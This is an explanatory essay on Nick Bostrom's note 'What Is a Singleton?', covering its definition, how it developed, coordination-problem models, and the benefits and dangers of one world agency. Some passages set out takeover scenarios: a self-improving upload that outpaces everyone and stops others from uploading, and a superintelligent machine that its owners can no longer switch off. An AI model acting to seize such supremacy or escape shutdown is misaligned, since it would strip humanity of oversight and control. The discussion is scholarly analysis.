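# Nick Bostrom's "What Is a Singleton?": the definition, the forms and the arguments

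## The paper, its origin and its definition of a singleton

In writing about humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a world controlled by a superintelligent machine, one that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member.

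Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* is a seven-page note, dated 2005 on his website, that appeared in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006 (volume 5, number 2, pages 48 to 54). Bostrom defines the term, gives examples, lists the potential benefits and risks of a singleton, and ends by saying he thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. The note is conceptual, with no data or formal model of its own, and several of its arguments are a few lines long and rely on longer works by other people.

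Bostrom uses the same word for a republic, a tyranny and a machine because all of them would be able to solve global coordination problems. He considers this ability important because an intelligent species that has it may develop very differently in the long run from one that doesn't.

### Global coordination problems

A global coordination problem is a situation in which every top-level power does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. An arms race is the easiest case to work through. Suppose there are two powers, A and B, each with a yearly output worth 100. Arming costs 20. A power that arms while the other stays unarmed can seize 40 from it, and if both arm, neither can seize anything. The numbers are purely illustrative, and they give four possible results:

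| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 120 |
| **A arms** | A 120, B 60 | A 80, B 80 |

A does better by arming whether B stays unarmed (120 against 100) or arms (80 against 60). B reasons the same way, so both arm and each ends up with 80, when each could have had 100. Neither has fought or miscalculated, but together they have spent 40 units on weapons that cancel each other out. This is why Bostrom remarks that arms races are costly even when they don't lead to war.

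A promise to disarm doesn't help much here, because each side still gains 20 by breaking it. An agency with power over both sides could help by changing the payoffs. If it reliably collected a fine of 30 from whoever armed, the 120 would drop to 90 and the 80 to 50, and each side would then do better by staying unarmed whatever the other did. A government can do this within a country, but the most powerful agencies in the world by definition have no one above them to do it.

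Some races are worse than the one in the table. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential, Bostrom (2002) discusses Mark Gubrud's argument about molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines to atomic precision. Two roughly balanced rivals with this technology would have a dominant incentive to keep escalating and, in a crisis, to strike first. As in the table, "dominant" means best whatever the other does. Bostrom doubts that treaties can always deal with such cases. Strategic bargaining may make it infeasible to buy off every holdout, even if everybody would gain from everybody signing, and a few holdouts with a sufficiently destructive technology are enough to undo the agreement.

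The participants need not be hostile to each other. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a million people who all want a certain kind of being to exist a long time from now. Each could pay into a conservation fund, but sees that one person's contribution will make a negligible difference and spends the money on something else. The beings disappear, although all million people would have preferred that everyone paid. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

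### The definition from 1998 to 2006

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" at least seven years before the date on his note. Eliezer Yudkowsky had credited him with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology" on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical technological change. Bostrom (1998) replied on 8 September, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, that this was potentially misleading, and repeated a definition he had given before. A singleton is a power that "does not face any external competition", and its behaviour is limited only by physical nature and the standards it imposes on itself. It could choose to have competition within itself, as ruthless as it wanted. He also restated a forecast he called the singleton thesis, and mentioned a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject.

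Ten weeks later, Bostrom was still looking for a really good definition. In a post of 22 November, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) offered some remarks instead. He wrote that the concept had "more to do with global efficiency" and did not imply a unity of mind. It left open what the efficiency was for. A singleton might adopt any of a large number of global goals, such as letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. By contrast, he considered one of the economist Robin Hanson's scenarios, a Darwinian race to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone is racing for, too wasteful globally to be compatible with a singleton.

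Hanson's race shows a weakness in the September wording. The racing colonists as a whole might face no external competition, yet they are plainly not a singleton, because nothing makes decisions for the whole group. The September definition excludes them only by calling a singleton a "power", which already assumes a single agent. The efficiency requirement is too strict, since a singleton that can allow savage competition within its borders can presumably allow a good deal of waste as well. The later versions drop the mention of efficiency but keep the idea behind it, that a singleton must be able to act as one.

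The next version stands in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom worries that competition may eventually weed out the activities people value. One society can't prevent this alone by subsidizing those activities, since less generous societies would outcompete it. The remedy may therefore require that there be "only one independent agent" at the highest level of organization, and such an organization is what he calls a singleton. The appendix outlines a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, which circulated as a draft in May 2001 and appeared in a book in 2004. There Bostrom speaks of a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level, and adds that this may be a world government but need not be. (The text on his website is a later revision that cites work from as late as 2009, so the exact wording may not be that of 2004.)

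The 2004 paper contains a second element of the final definition. Bostrom argues there that a singleton could be sure of its stability only if it had no external competitors and regulated its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. The opening paragraph of the note printed in 2006 lists the ability to prevent internal threats among the powers of any singleton, rather than as a condition for a singleton to last.

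In the note's first footnote, Bostrom describes it as a write-up of "informal remarks" that he had published in 2002, but he doesn't give their title. The most likely source is the appendix to *Existential Risks*, which came out in a journal that year. The appendix defines "singleton" and already makes the point that a singleton need not be a monolith, with a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples. Bostrom introduces it as a suggestive narrative rather than a rigorous proof, which fits "informal". However, the note's references don't include *Existential Risks*, which is slight evidence against the appendix. Another possible source is an earlier version of the note itself. *Nick Bostrom's home page*, as it stood in about March 2003, lists a piece titled "What is a singleton?" among "half-baked" working papers. Some version was therefore online well before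 2005, and he may have counted posting it as publishing it.

### The single agency and its two powers

The definition printed in 2006 describes a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom writes that its powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

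The phrase "Among its powers would be" leaves it a little unclear whether the powers are part of the definition or only follow from it. It seems better to treat them as requirements, because Bostrom calls the ability to solve global coordination problems the one essential property of every singleton, and an agency without these powers would lack that ability. In the arms-race example, such an agency either could not collect the fine or might not survive the attempt.

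The phrase "at the highest level" excludes any world with several independent powers at the top, whether two superpowers in a standoff or some two hundred sovereign states. A singleton can still contain any number of states, firms and individuals making their own decisions, so long as none of them equals the agency at the top. "Agency" is meant broadly enough to include a whole population united by shared values. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order but also uses the word for the agency itself, as when he says that a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, though the difference seems to matter little.

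The first power sets a demanding standard. A leading state would not meet it if it stayed on top only because its rivals hadn't combined against it. Nor would a world federation that might lose a civil war or be unable to stop its largest members from leaving. Elections are harder to judge, because a democratic world republic can be a singleton even though its voters can vote out the government. The supremacy must then be that of the constitutional order, not of whoever holds office, which fits the concern with challenges to the "constitution" in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

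If a singleton can prevent *any* threat to its existence, it seems permanent unless it chooses otherwise. Yet at the end of the note Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in the right way. The two statements are compatible if an agency can have this power at one time and lose it later. On that reading, an order that could defeat every challenger today but will collapse in three centuries is a singleton until it collapses.

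An agency can be secure without having effective control over its domain. An automated defence system that could destroy any attacker but had no other influence on the planet would be secure, but it could not settle who gets which land or make anyone pay for a common project. Bostrom does not explain why he chose taxation and territory as his examples, but they match problems he cares about. In both *Existential Risks* and *The Future of Human Evolution* he proposes taxes to keep valued ways of life competitive, and a race to colonize space is a contest for territory that nobody owns yet. He sets no threshold for "effective" or "major", so some cases will be unclear, such as an agency that can tax but can't move a border.

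The 2006 definition is stricter than that of September 1998 in one respect. A world government with no external competition, but paralysed by a rebellion it cannot put down, fails the 2006 test because it can neither remove the internal threat nor run its domain. The 2006 definition also makes classification easier. The older wording allowed only physical nature and self-imposed standards as limits, which raised the question of whether a government that must obey its voters is limiting itself. The 2006 wording lists what the agency must be able to do, and a republic can do those things as well as a dictator can.

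### Causal contact and the size of the domain

"World" in "world order" does not mean planet Earth. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach.

Whether a government counts as a singleton can depend on facts outside its borders. Suppose a world republic governs Earth and a settlement on Mars, and the settlement then wins its independence. The republic is no longer a singleton, though its laws and institutions on Earth may not have changed. Similarly, if there were undetected aliens within reach, people living under a world government would be wrong to think they lived in a singleton, and would have no way of knowing it.

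Colonies count against a singleton only if they are independent. In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers how an order spread over cosmic distances could hold together for millions of years, and treats this as fundamentally a technical problem. The singleton could give all its colonizers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law requiring them to pass that desire on to any descendants. It could also delay large-scale colonization until it could do this reliably. Such colonies would still be part of the singleton, no matter how long messages took to reach them.

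The note uses both "causal contact" and "within reach", which are not quite the same test. Two civilizations might be close enough to exchange radio signals but too far apart to send each other ships or weapons. They would be in causal contact, but it's doubtful that either would be within the other's reach in the sense that matters for supremacy. Bostrom doesn't address this case. Since the condition is meant to exclude rivals, the more natural reading is that an outside civilization matters if it could compete with the singleton or threaten it, which it might be able to do even by radio, with a sufficiently clever message.

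### What a singleton need not be

A singleton can be one unitary mind or many independent ones, as Bostrom said in the first remark of his November 1998 post. It does not have to be uniform, either. In the note, Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, in which an enormous variety of agents pursue their own disparate goals, and he adds that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton itself does. *The Future of Human Evolution* grants that a singleton is a monolith in one trivial sense, in that it must have some mechanism or decision procedure for solving its internal coordination problems.

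People living under a singleton might barely notice it. A superintelligent machine, for example, might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, keeping the peace and doing little else. Some singletons would have the familiar vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency and a tendency to micromanage, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all would.

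In the abstract on the journal publisher's website, Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and he recommends only those "of a good type". The essential property of a singleton is an ability, which it could leave unused or use for terrible ends. A world government that let its provinces ruin one another in an arms race would still be a singleton if it could have stopped them.

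## How to tell whether a world order is a singleton

The 2006 definition comes down to three questions about a world order, real or imagined:

- Is there a single agency at the top, with no independent rival within reach?
- Is that agency secure, meaning that it could defeat any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside?
- Does it have control, meaning that it could decide major features of its domain, such as taxes and who holds which territory?

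A singleton needs a yes to all three. A long peace doesn't prove that anyone has security or control.

### Governments and alliances

A world government meets Bostrom's test most easily. The sociologist Max Weber described the state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether choice or competition will shape the long-term future, Guive Assadi extends this account to all of human civilization. A body with such a monopoly could put down rebellions and collect taxes. Legitimacy matters less for Bostrom's test, though. A world dictatorship that everyone detests is still a singleton if nobody can overthrow it, and being loved doesn't make a world parliament a singleton if it can't enforce its laws.

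Suppose a dictator's guards could replace him with one of their own, and the state would carry on as before. If the dictator himself counts as the agency, there is no singleton, because he isn't secure, but if the regime does, there may well be one. Counting the regime seems better, because it treats a dictatorship the same way as a democracy whose voters can change the government but not overthrow the constitution.

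In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom adds "a stable alliance of leading powers" to the list of forms a singleton can take. An ordinary alliance is not a singleton, because a member that can leave is still an independent power. But Bostrom imagines a general war over resources among technologically advanced agents who can permanently commit to one side and prove that they have, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and by using technology that controls motivation. Coalitions bargain for the allegiance of agents who haven't yet chosen a side. Once one coalition has won, its members can't defect, and the alliance is in effect a global regime that can enforce basic laws on them.

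### Machines and uploads

According to Bostrom, a superintelligent machine would be a singleton only if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, because the machine's owners might still be able to switch it off.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom describes how a mind might get from intelligence to supremacy. His example is a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. The copying might involve freezing, slicing and scanning a brain, using software to reconstruct its neurons and the strength of their connections, and then running the reconstruction on a computer. If this worked, the upload would have the original person's memories, skills and values.

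An upload would be much easier to improve than a brain. It could run faster or on more hardware, and someone could streamline its design. Beyond a certain point it might be clever enough to find further improvements itself, and each improved version would be better at finding the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload would reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else remained at roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology, and prevent anyone else from uploading.

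Only the last step makes the upload a singleton. Until then, it is the most intelligent mind in a world that other people control. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the word "suddenly", because if each round of improvement took several years, other people could upload and enhance themselves in the meantime, and a handful of rivals might end up at the top. Bostrom also says only that vast intellectual superiority "may well" bring correspondingly great power. He doesn't explain how a mind inside a computer would gain control of factories or armies before its hosts turned it off. The scenario also assumes that uploading arrives before human-level AI, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2002.

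A small group of people might instead control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, which Bostrom treats as a possible origin of a world government. If these owners can still change its goals, they seem to be the agency at the top, and so the singleton, with the machine as their instrument. If they can't, the machine is the singleton. If they can change its goals but might fight one another over what those should be, the arrangement isn't secure.

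A machine that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost undetectable is harder to classify. It has the control a singleton needs if it could also collect a tax or move a border when its goals called for it. If it could only prevent wars, it is not a singleton, just as an automated defence system that can only repel attackers is not one. The people living under it might see no difference between the two cases. A great variety of independent ways of life would not be evidence against a singleton either, because Bostrom suggests that such a machine might deliberately increase diversity, for instance with evolutionary algorithms, if that served its goals.

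To judge whether a machine can tax, it seems sensible to ask whether anything other than its own goals stands in the way. A machine's choices follow from its goals, so one might say that it can't tax if those goals rule out taxation for ever. But by that reasoning, a world republic whose constitution forbade some tax would lose control merely by obeying its own law.

### Shared values

A singleton could also form without anyone planning it. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to share fundamentally the same values or goals, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who held them as an agency. This form is the hardest to accept, because agreement about values doesn't by itself produce a decision.

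Two cultures that each value their own survival above everything else have the same value in a sense, but they could still fight over a river. The shared goals must therefore concern the same outcome for everyone. Sharing only some goals may not be enough. The million people who failed to pay into the conservation fund all wanted the same beings to survive, but each also had private uses for the money. If they had shared all their goals, they would have had no competing uses for it.

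They might still disagree about facts, such as whether a new weapon is dangerous, or need to choose among equally good plans. They would then need some way to pool information and make decisions. Assadi discusses converging preferences separately from world government, as something that could make coordination among separate actors easier. That seems the better classification when the actors have no common procedure for making decisions.

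Another difficulty is that values can change. Bostrom points out that people may develop new preferences or have offspring who don't share theirs. A population united by its values would be secure only if it could restrain those who later rejected them, and it would then have something close to a government, though one with unusually broad support.

### A moral code that enforces itself

A world order can be a singleton without universal agreement if people have a reason to behave as though they agreed. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. If enough agents accept it, and monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, others may find it in their interest to adopt it too, and the code could become universal.

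*The Future of Human Evolution* cites an unpublished work by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, "Moral Vision", for a scenario of this kind. The full title in Miller's publication list, *all publications by topic*, is "Moral vision: Effective altruism and ethical investment through augmented reality". Miller wrote it in 2000 for *The Economist*'s essay competition on the world in 2050.

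A simple model shows what "enough" and "feasible enough" might require. The model and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bostrom or Miller. Agents meet at random, and an agent that follows the code gives a benefit *b* to anyone it identifies as another follower. Following the code lowers an agent's payoff by *c*. A share *p* of agents follow it, and monitoring identifies an agent correctly with probability *q*.

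A follower gets the benefit when it meets another follower (probability *p*) who recognizes it (probability *q*), so its expected gain is *pqb* − *c*. An outsider gets the benefit only when a follower mistakes it for one of their own, which gives it *p*(1 − *q*)*b*. Subtracting the outsider's gain from the follower's shows that joining pays when

*p*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, the expected gains are as follows:

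| Share complying | Follower, 90% accuracy | Outsider, 90% accuracy | Follower, 60% accuracy | Outsider, 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When monitoring is 90% accurate, the code spreads to everyone once more than 37.5% follow it, because outsiders then do better by joining. Below that threshold, followers do better by leaving and the code dies out. Self-interest can't explain how the code reaches the threshold, so conviction or force would have to bring it that far. When monitoring is only 60% accurate, outsiders pass for followers so often that they never do better by joining, even if everyone else complies. With these numbers, accuracy must exceed 65% for the code to have any chance of holding.

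The model gives every agent the same need for favours, but a superpower might need very little from anyone else. If the benefit were worth only 2 to it, it would lose more than it gained by joining, even if monitoring were perfect and everyone complied. A code that relied entirely on withholding favours could therefore bind weaker agents but not the strongest power, and so fail the test of security. Its followers would need some way to punish or disarm such a power.

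Bostrom adds that a universally adopted code must also be prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. The model doesn't depend on what the code tells people to do, so a rule that everyone must wear a hat could spread in the same way. But nobody could use that rule to stop an arms race, even if the whole world obeyed it. To give control, the code would have to cover matters such as contributions to common projects, limits on weapons and the settlement of rival claims to land.

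### Two arrangements that fail the test

Bostrom counts the United Nations among the most ambitious attempts so far at a "limited" form of world government, but it lacks both security and control. It has no army, and each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself. It also depends on dues that it can't force members to pay, and it can't redraw a border against the will of a major power. Assadi observes that global institutions generally can't use force against states that defy them, and rely on weaker inducements such as aid and market access. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Assadi thinks such organizations would become a world government if they could ever enforce their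 decisions directly.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, is further from being a singleton. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and says that the text remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, for the technology site The Next Web, that Google and Meta hadn't signed either.

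The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced AI models, and early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But the declaration leaves oversight with national authorities and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA complains it lacks enforcement power.

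The Call can't stop a signatory from leaving or an outsider from ignoring it, so it has no security. It doesn't control even AI, let alone taxes or territory. It doesn't create a single agency either, and its text states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

### Whether the concept is too broad

Cooperation without a ruler sometimes works. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who found a way to prevent overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, and the fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. The fishers still lived under a national government, but Assadi's other example, the campaign to limit the use of CFCs because they damage the ozone layer, succeeded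 among sovereign states.

These cases bear on Bostrom's claim in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a singleton could control evolution, which he presents as a problem of global coordination. If any arrangement that solves such problems counts as a singleton, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to build one. This worry arises from his broad use of "agency" and from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he lists a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, self-enforcing global norms and an alien overlord as possible forms. He leaves the convergence of values off the list, but he makes the ability to solve all major global coordination problems the defining characteristic of a singleton, whereas in the 2006 note he described it as a property that all singletons share.

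Assadi gives a borderline case where the classification depends on the wording. Between 1781 and 1789, under the Articles of Confederation, the United States had a common Congress but left most power with the member states. Assadi isn't sure whether Weber would have called it one state or many, or whether a similar worldwide confederation would be a world government or only strong coordination among separate powers.

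The 2006 definition gives a firmer answer. The Congress of the 1780s could ask the states for money but couldn't tax, so a worldwide copy would lack control, at least over taxation. If such a confederation nevertheless prevented arms races for centuries because its members chose to cooperate, it would be a counterexample, on the 2006 definition, to the claim that only a singleton can solve such problems. On the 2014 wording, a supporter of the claim could reply that the confederation must have been a singleton. The 2006 definition is therefore better for testing the claim, because it describes what an agency must be able to do without assuming that nothing else could solve the problems.

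Bostrom groups such different structures under one concept because of their ability to solve global coordination problems. This is a good reason if they all have that ability, but some may have more of it than others. A world government could ban a newly invented weapon, while a moral code that spread before the invention might not cover it, and nobody would have the authority to add a rule unless the code included a procedure for amending it.

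Assadi also describes an alternative that would not count as a singleton even on a broad reading of "agency". If technology gave defenders a strong enough advantage, local authorities could ignore competitive pressure and keep customs that made them less productive, without fear of conquest. They wouldn't need to agree or even talk to one another. People might then keep much of what they value without a singleton.

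## How to weigh the advantages of a singleton against its dangers

Because nobody could defy a singleton, it could prevent certain disasters but would be very hard to correct if it went wrong. Bostrom writes that it could avoid arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, extreme inequality after a technological breakthrough, and evolution towards a future that nobody would want. He says only that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent powers at the top. The arms race is the simplest of the four, since an enforcer only has to ensure that no one gains by arming.

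### Inequality after a breakthrough

One state, or even one person, might gain a technological lead large enough to stop all others from catching up, and use it to seize most of the world's wealth. Bostrom points out that the winner might then form a singleton. The danger is therefore a reason to create a fairer singleton before anyone gains such a lead, while nobody knows who will win, but not a reason to prefer singletons in general to a multipolar world, which has several independent powers at the top level.

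Timing matters because an agreement to share becomes harder to reach as it becomes clearer who is ahead. In an invented example, ten states compete for a prize worth 100, and each values wealth by its square root, so every extra unit matters less than the one before. A guaranteed tenth of the prize is worth about 3.2 to a state, while a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize is worth only 1, so all ten would rather share. But a state that puts its own chance of winning at 60% values the gamble at 6 and will refuse to share.

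### The race for space

For the claim that rival colonists would burn up the cosmic commons, the resources of space that nobody yet owns, Bostrom relies on a model by Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists who send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. A colony grows for a time *s* and then launches *N* seeds, which fly a distance *x* at speed *v*. Leaving aside the time needed to stop, each generation takes

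*T* = *s* + *x*/*v*

and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. If *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, a colony at the frontier leaves *N*/*A* successors. The settlers who end up at the frontier are those with the highest *x*/*T* among all who leave at least one surviving successor per colony.

For example, suppose seeds fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one in a hundred survives. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Hanson.

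| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Surviving successors | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300 | 3 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.167 |

Colonists who wait 80 years triple in number each generation, but others reach every new star before them. Those who wait only 40 years advance fastest but soon die out. Those who wait 60 years just replace themselves, and they are the ones who stay at the frontier. Hanson's general reason is that a frontier lineage with more than one successor per colony could always give up some of that growth to move a little faster. Settlers who spent resources on anything but expansion would fall behind, so those at the frontier would have almost nothing to spare for comfort or art, whatever the first colonists had wanted.

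The result depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change them, that colonies are free to act on those values, that technology has stopped improving, and that the race has gone on long enough for selection to take effect. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter for general readers, Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that similar assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

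That chapter also supports Bostrom's view that a singleton could prevent the race, provided it began early enough. A strong central government that kept all colonists to nearly the same goals for a million years could set the pace of expansion. While the region around Earth was still growing and innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions could overrun any colonists who broke the rules. Once growth there slowed, no expedition could catch the fastest colonists.

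However, "burn up" is a slightly misleading summary of the model. Hanson predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier, because few colonists stay behind and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. Some of the loss would come from leaving resources unused, and a patient civilization could in principle return to use them.

A civilization whose values put it at a competitive disadvantage might not have to lose the race to expand. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with first arguing, in 2012, that groups with such values could compete hard at first and act on their values later. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can race just as hard until its probes reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, its probes need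 to carry only some extra instructions, a tiny addition to the navigational and technical data that every probe needs. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be 0.01 light-years behind after travelling 10 billion light-years, which is less than the random variation caused by collisions and uneven distances between stars. Such a small delay would be decisive only if the race never ended, and the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

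Hanson agreed that this could work for a group that controlled a large share of the initial frontier, but answered that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The self-control would have to last for billions of years. But Bostrom's plan for holding a singleton together across space is to give every colonizer a lasting desire to obey its laws. If engineers could do that, they could presumably also build lasting patience into the probes of a civilization that was not a singleton. Shulman's argument therefore weakens the case for a singleton considerably, unless colonists can easily capture one another's systems, in which case a civilization that stopped to enjoy its resources might lose them.

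### Evolution without a guide

Competition might do similar damage even if no one leaves Earth. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that we can't assume evolution will keep producing better forms of life just because it has so far. Our past may have been lucky, and only planets with that kind of luck would have observers to look back on it.

He then imagines a world of uploads who can buy mental abilities as firms now buy services. An upload has little reason to know arithmetic if a specialist module does it better, or to make its own decisions if an executive module can manage its affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, which gives them a market advantage. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors replace them over time. The result could be an immensely rich and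 intricate society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because love, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

People can afford pleasures such as play and art today because the economy has long grown faster than the population. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Even if they spread through space in all directions at the speed of light, the resources they added each year would grow only as the square of time, while the number of copies could grow exponentially. Average income would then fall to roughly what an upload needs to keep running, and any inefficiency could be fatal. Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as signals of quality, like a peacock's tail, though an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might provide the same information using fewer resources.

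Bostrom uses *eudaemonic* to describe agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even when this makes them less competitive. One way to protect them would be to prevent other kinds of agent from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop copying mistakes, but new kinds could still emerge from learning or from new combinations of modules. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. The alternative is to change the fitness function, the conditions that determine which kinds of agent multiply. A government could do this by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing eudaemonic minds.

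Bostrom argues that no local power could keep up this subsidy, because it would make that power less productive than its rivals. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that two states start out equal, and one grows by 2% a year because it protects eudaemonic agents, while the other grows by 3%. After 500 years the first state has less than 1% of their combined output, though it is about 20,000 times richer than when it started. Its rival might conquer it, or it might foresee falling behind and drop the policy early. Bostrom would call the outcome a disaster even if the state survived, because nearly all the resources would have gone to agents that do little or nothing of value with them. A singleton avoids this problem because it has no rivals.

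The argument is conditional, since Bostrom doesn't claim that evolution will take this course by default. He allows that minds may work best in packages of about human complexity, with language, arithmetic and decision-making tailored to one another. If so, minds that outsourced these functions would have no advantage.

### Whether only a singleton could do it

Even if evolution took this course, the phrase "only a singleton" may be too strong. Assadi discusses two alternatives to a singleton: strong coordination among separate powers and a strong advantage for defence.

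The leading powers might all agree to protect eudaemonic agents. Each would gain by cheating, so they would need to verify compliance and make their promises binding. Assadi illustrates the difficulty of making promises binding with two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources in that proportion, but this would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Possible remedies include large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, reliable lie detectors, and "treaty bots", machines that the parties build together to enforce their bargain.

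Building a machine jointly with an adversary is risky. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software to inspect nuclear warheads, hiding a fault in code that looked honest. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. If powers could overcome such problems, they could control evolution by treaty, without a singleton.

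Assadi offers the Andaman Islanders as a possible precedent for a strong defensive advantage, since they could remain hunter-gatherers because farming peoples had no ships able to reach them. The state with less than 1% of output might be just as safe. But defence would not win it a larger share of the resources that nobody owns yet, and it would protect a cruel government as well as a kind one. Assadi also thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour defence in the long run.

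Eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton if defence were strong enough. Bostrom's claim is more convincing if the aim is for them to have *most* of the resources, because then only a binding agreement among all the leading powers could substitute for a singleton.

### If the singleton goes bad

States can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, the whole civilization goes bad. Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of turning bad, independently of the others. The expected share of people living under a bad government is 10% whether there is one government or ten of equal size. But the chance that everyone lives under a bad government is one in ten with a singleton and one in ten billion with ten governments. The chance that no one does is 90% with a singleton and about 35% with ten governments.

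Whether a singleton is better than several governments depends on what one bad state could do to the rest. Ten governments would be more dangerous than one if a single bad state could destroy everyone with a new weapon, but less dangerous if the other nine could contain and eventually reform it.

Bostrom lists several ways outsiders can help when a state stagnates: competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, technology may filter in from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work on a bad singleton. The loss of emigration is central to the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, which also warns that voter ignorance, already a problem for national democracies, would be worse in a world state.

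In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the example of other societies can weaken totalitarian rule. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so he does not think it ended because it was unworkable. In his account, it softened when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for it, and an important reason for their doubts was that they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A totalitarian state can cut itself off, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because its leaders would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

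Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. These are one economist's guesses, and in a post for Econlib (2008) he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. But the 250-fold difference shows that he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether there is more than one country.

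He also believes that totalitarian governments are bad at noticing disasters, because their officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin's rapid development of nuclear weapons showed. A bad singleton might therefore be able to solve global coordination problems and still overlook some of the worst ones.

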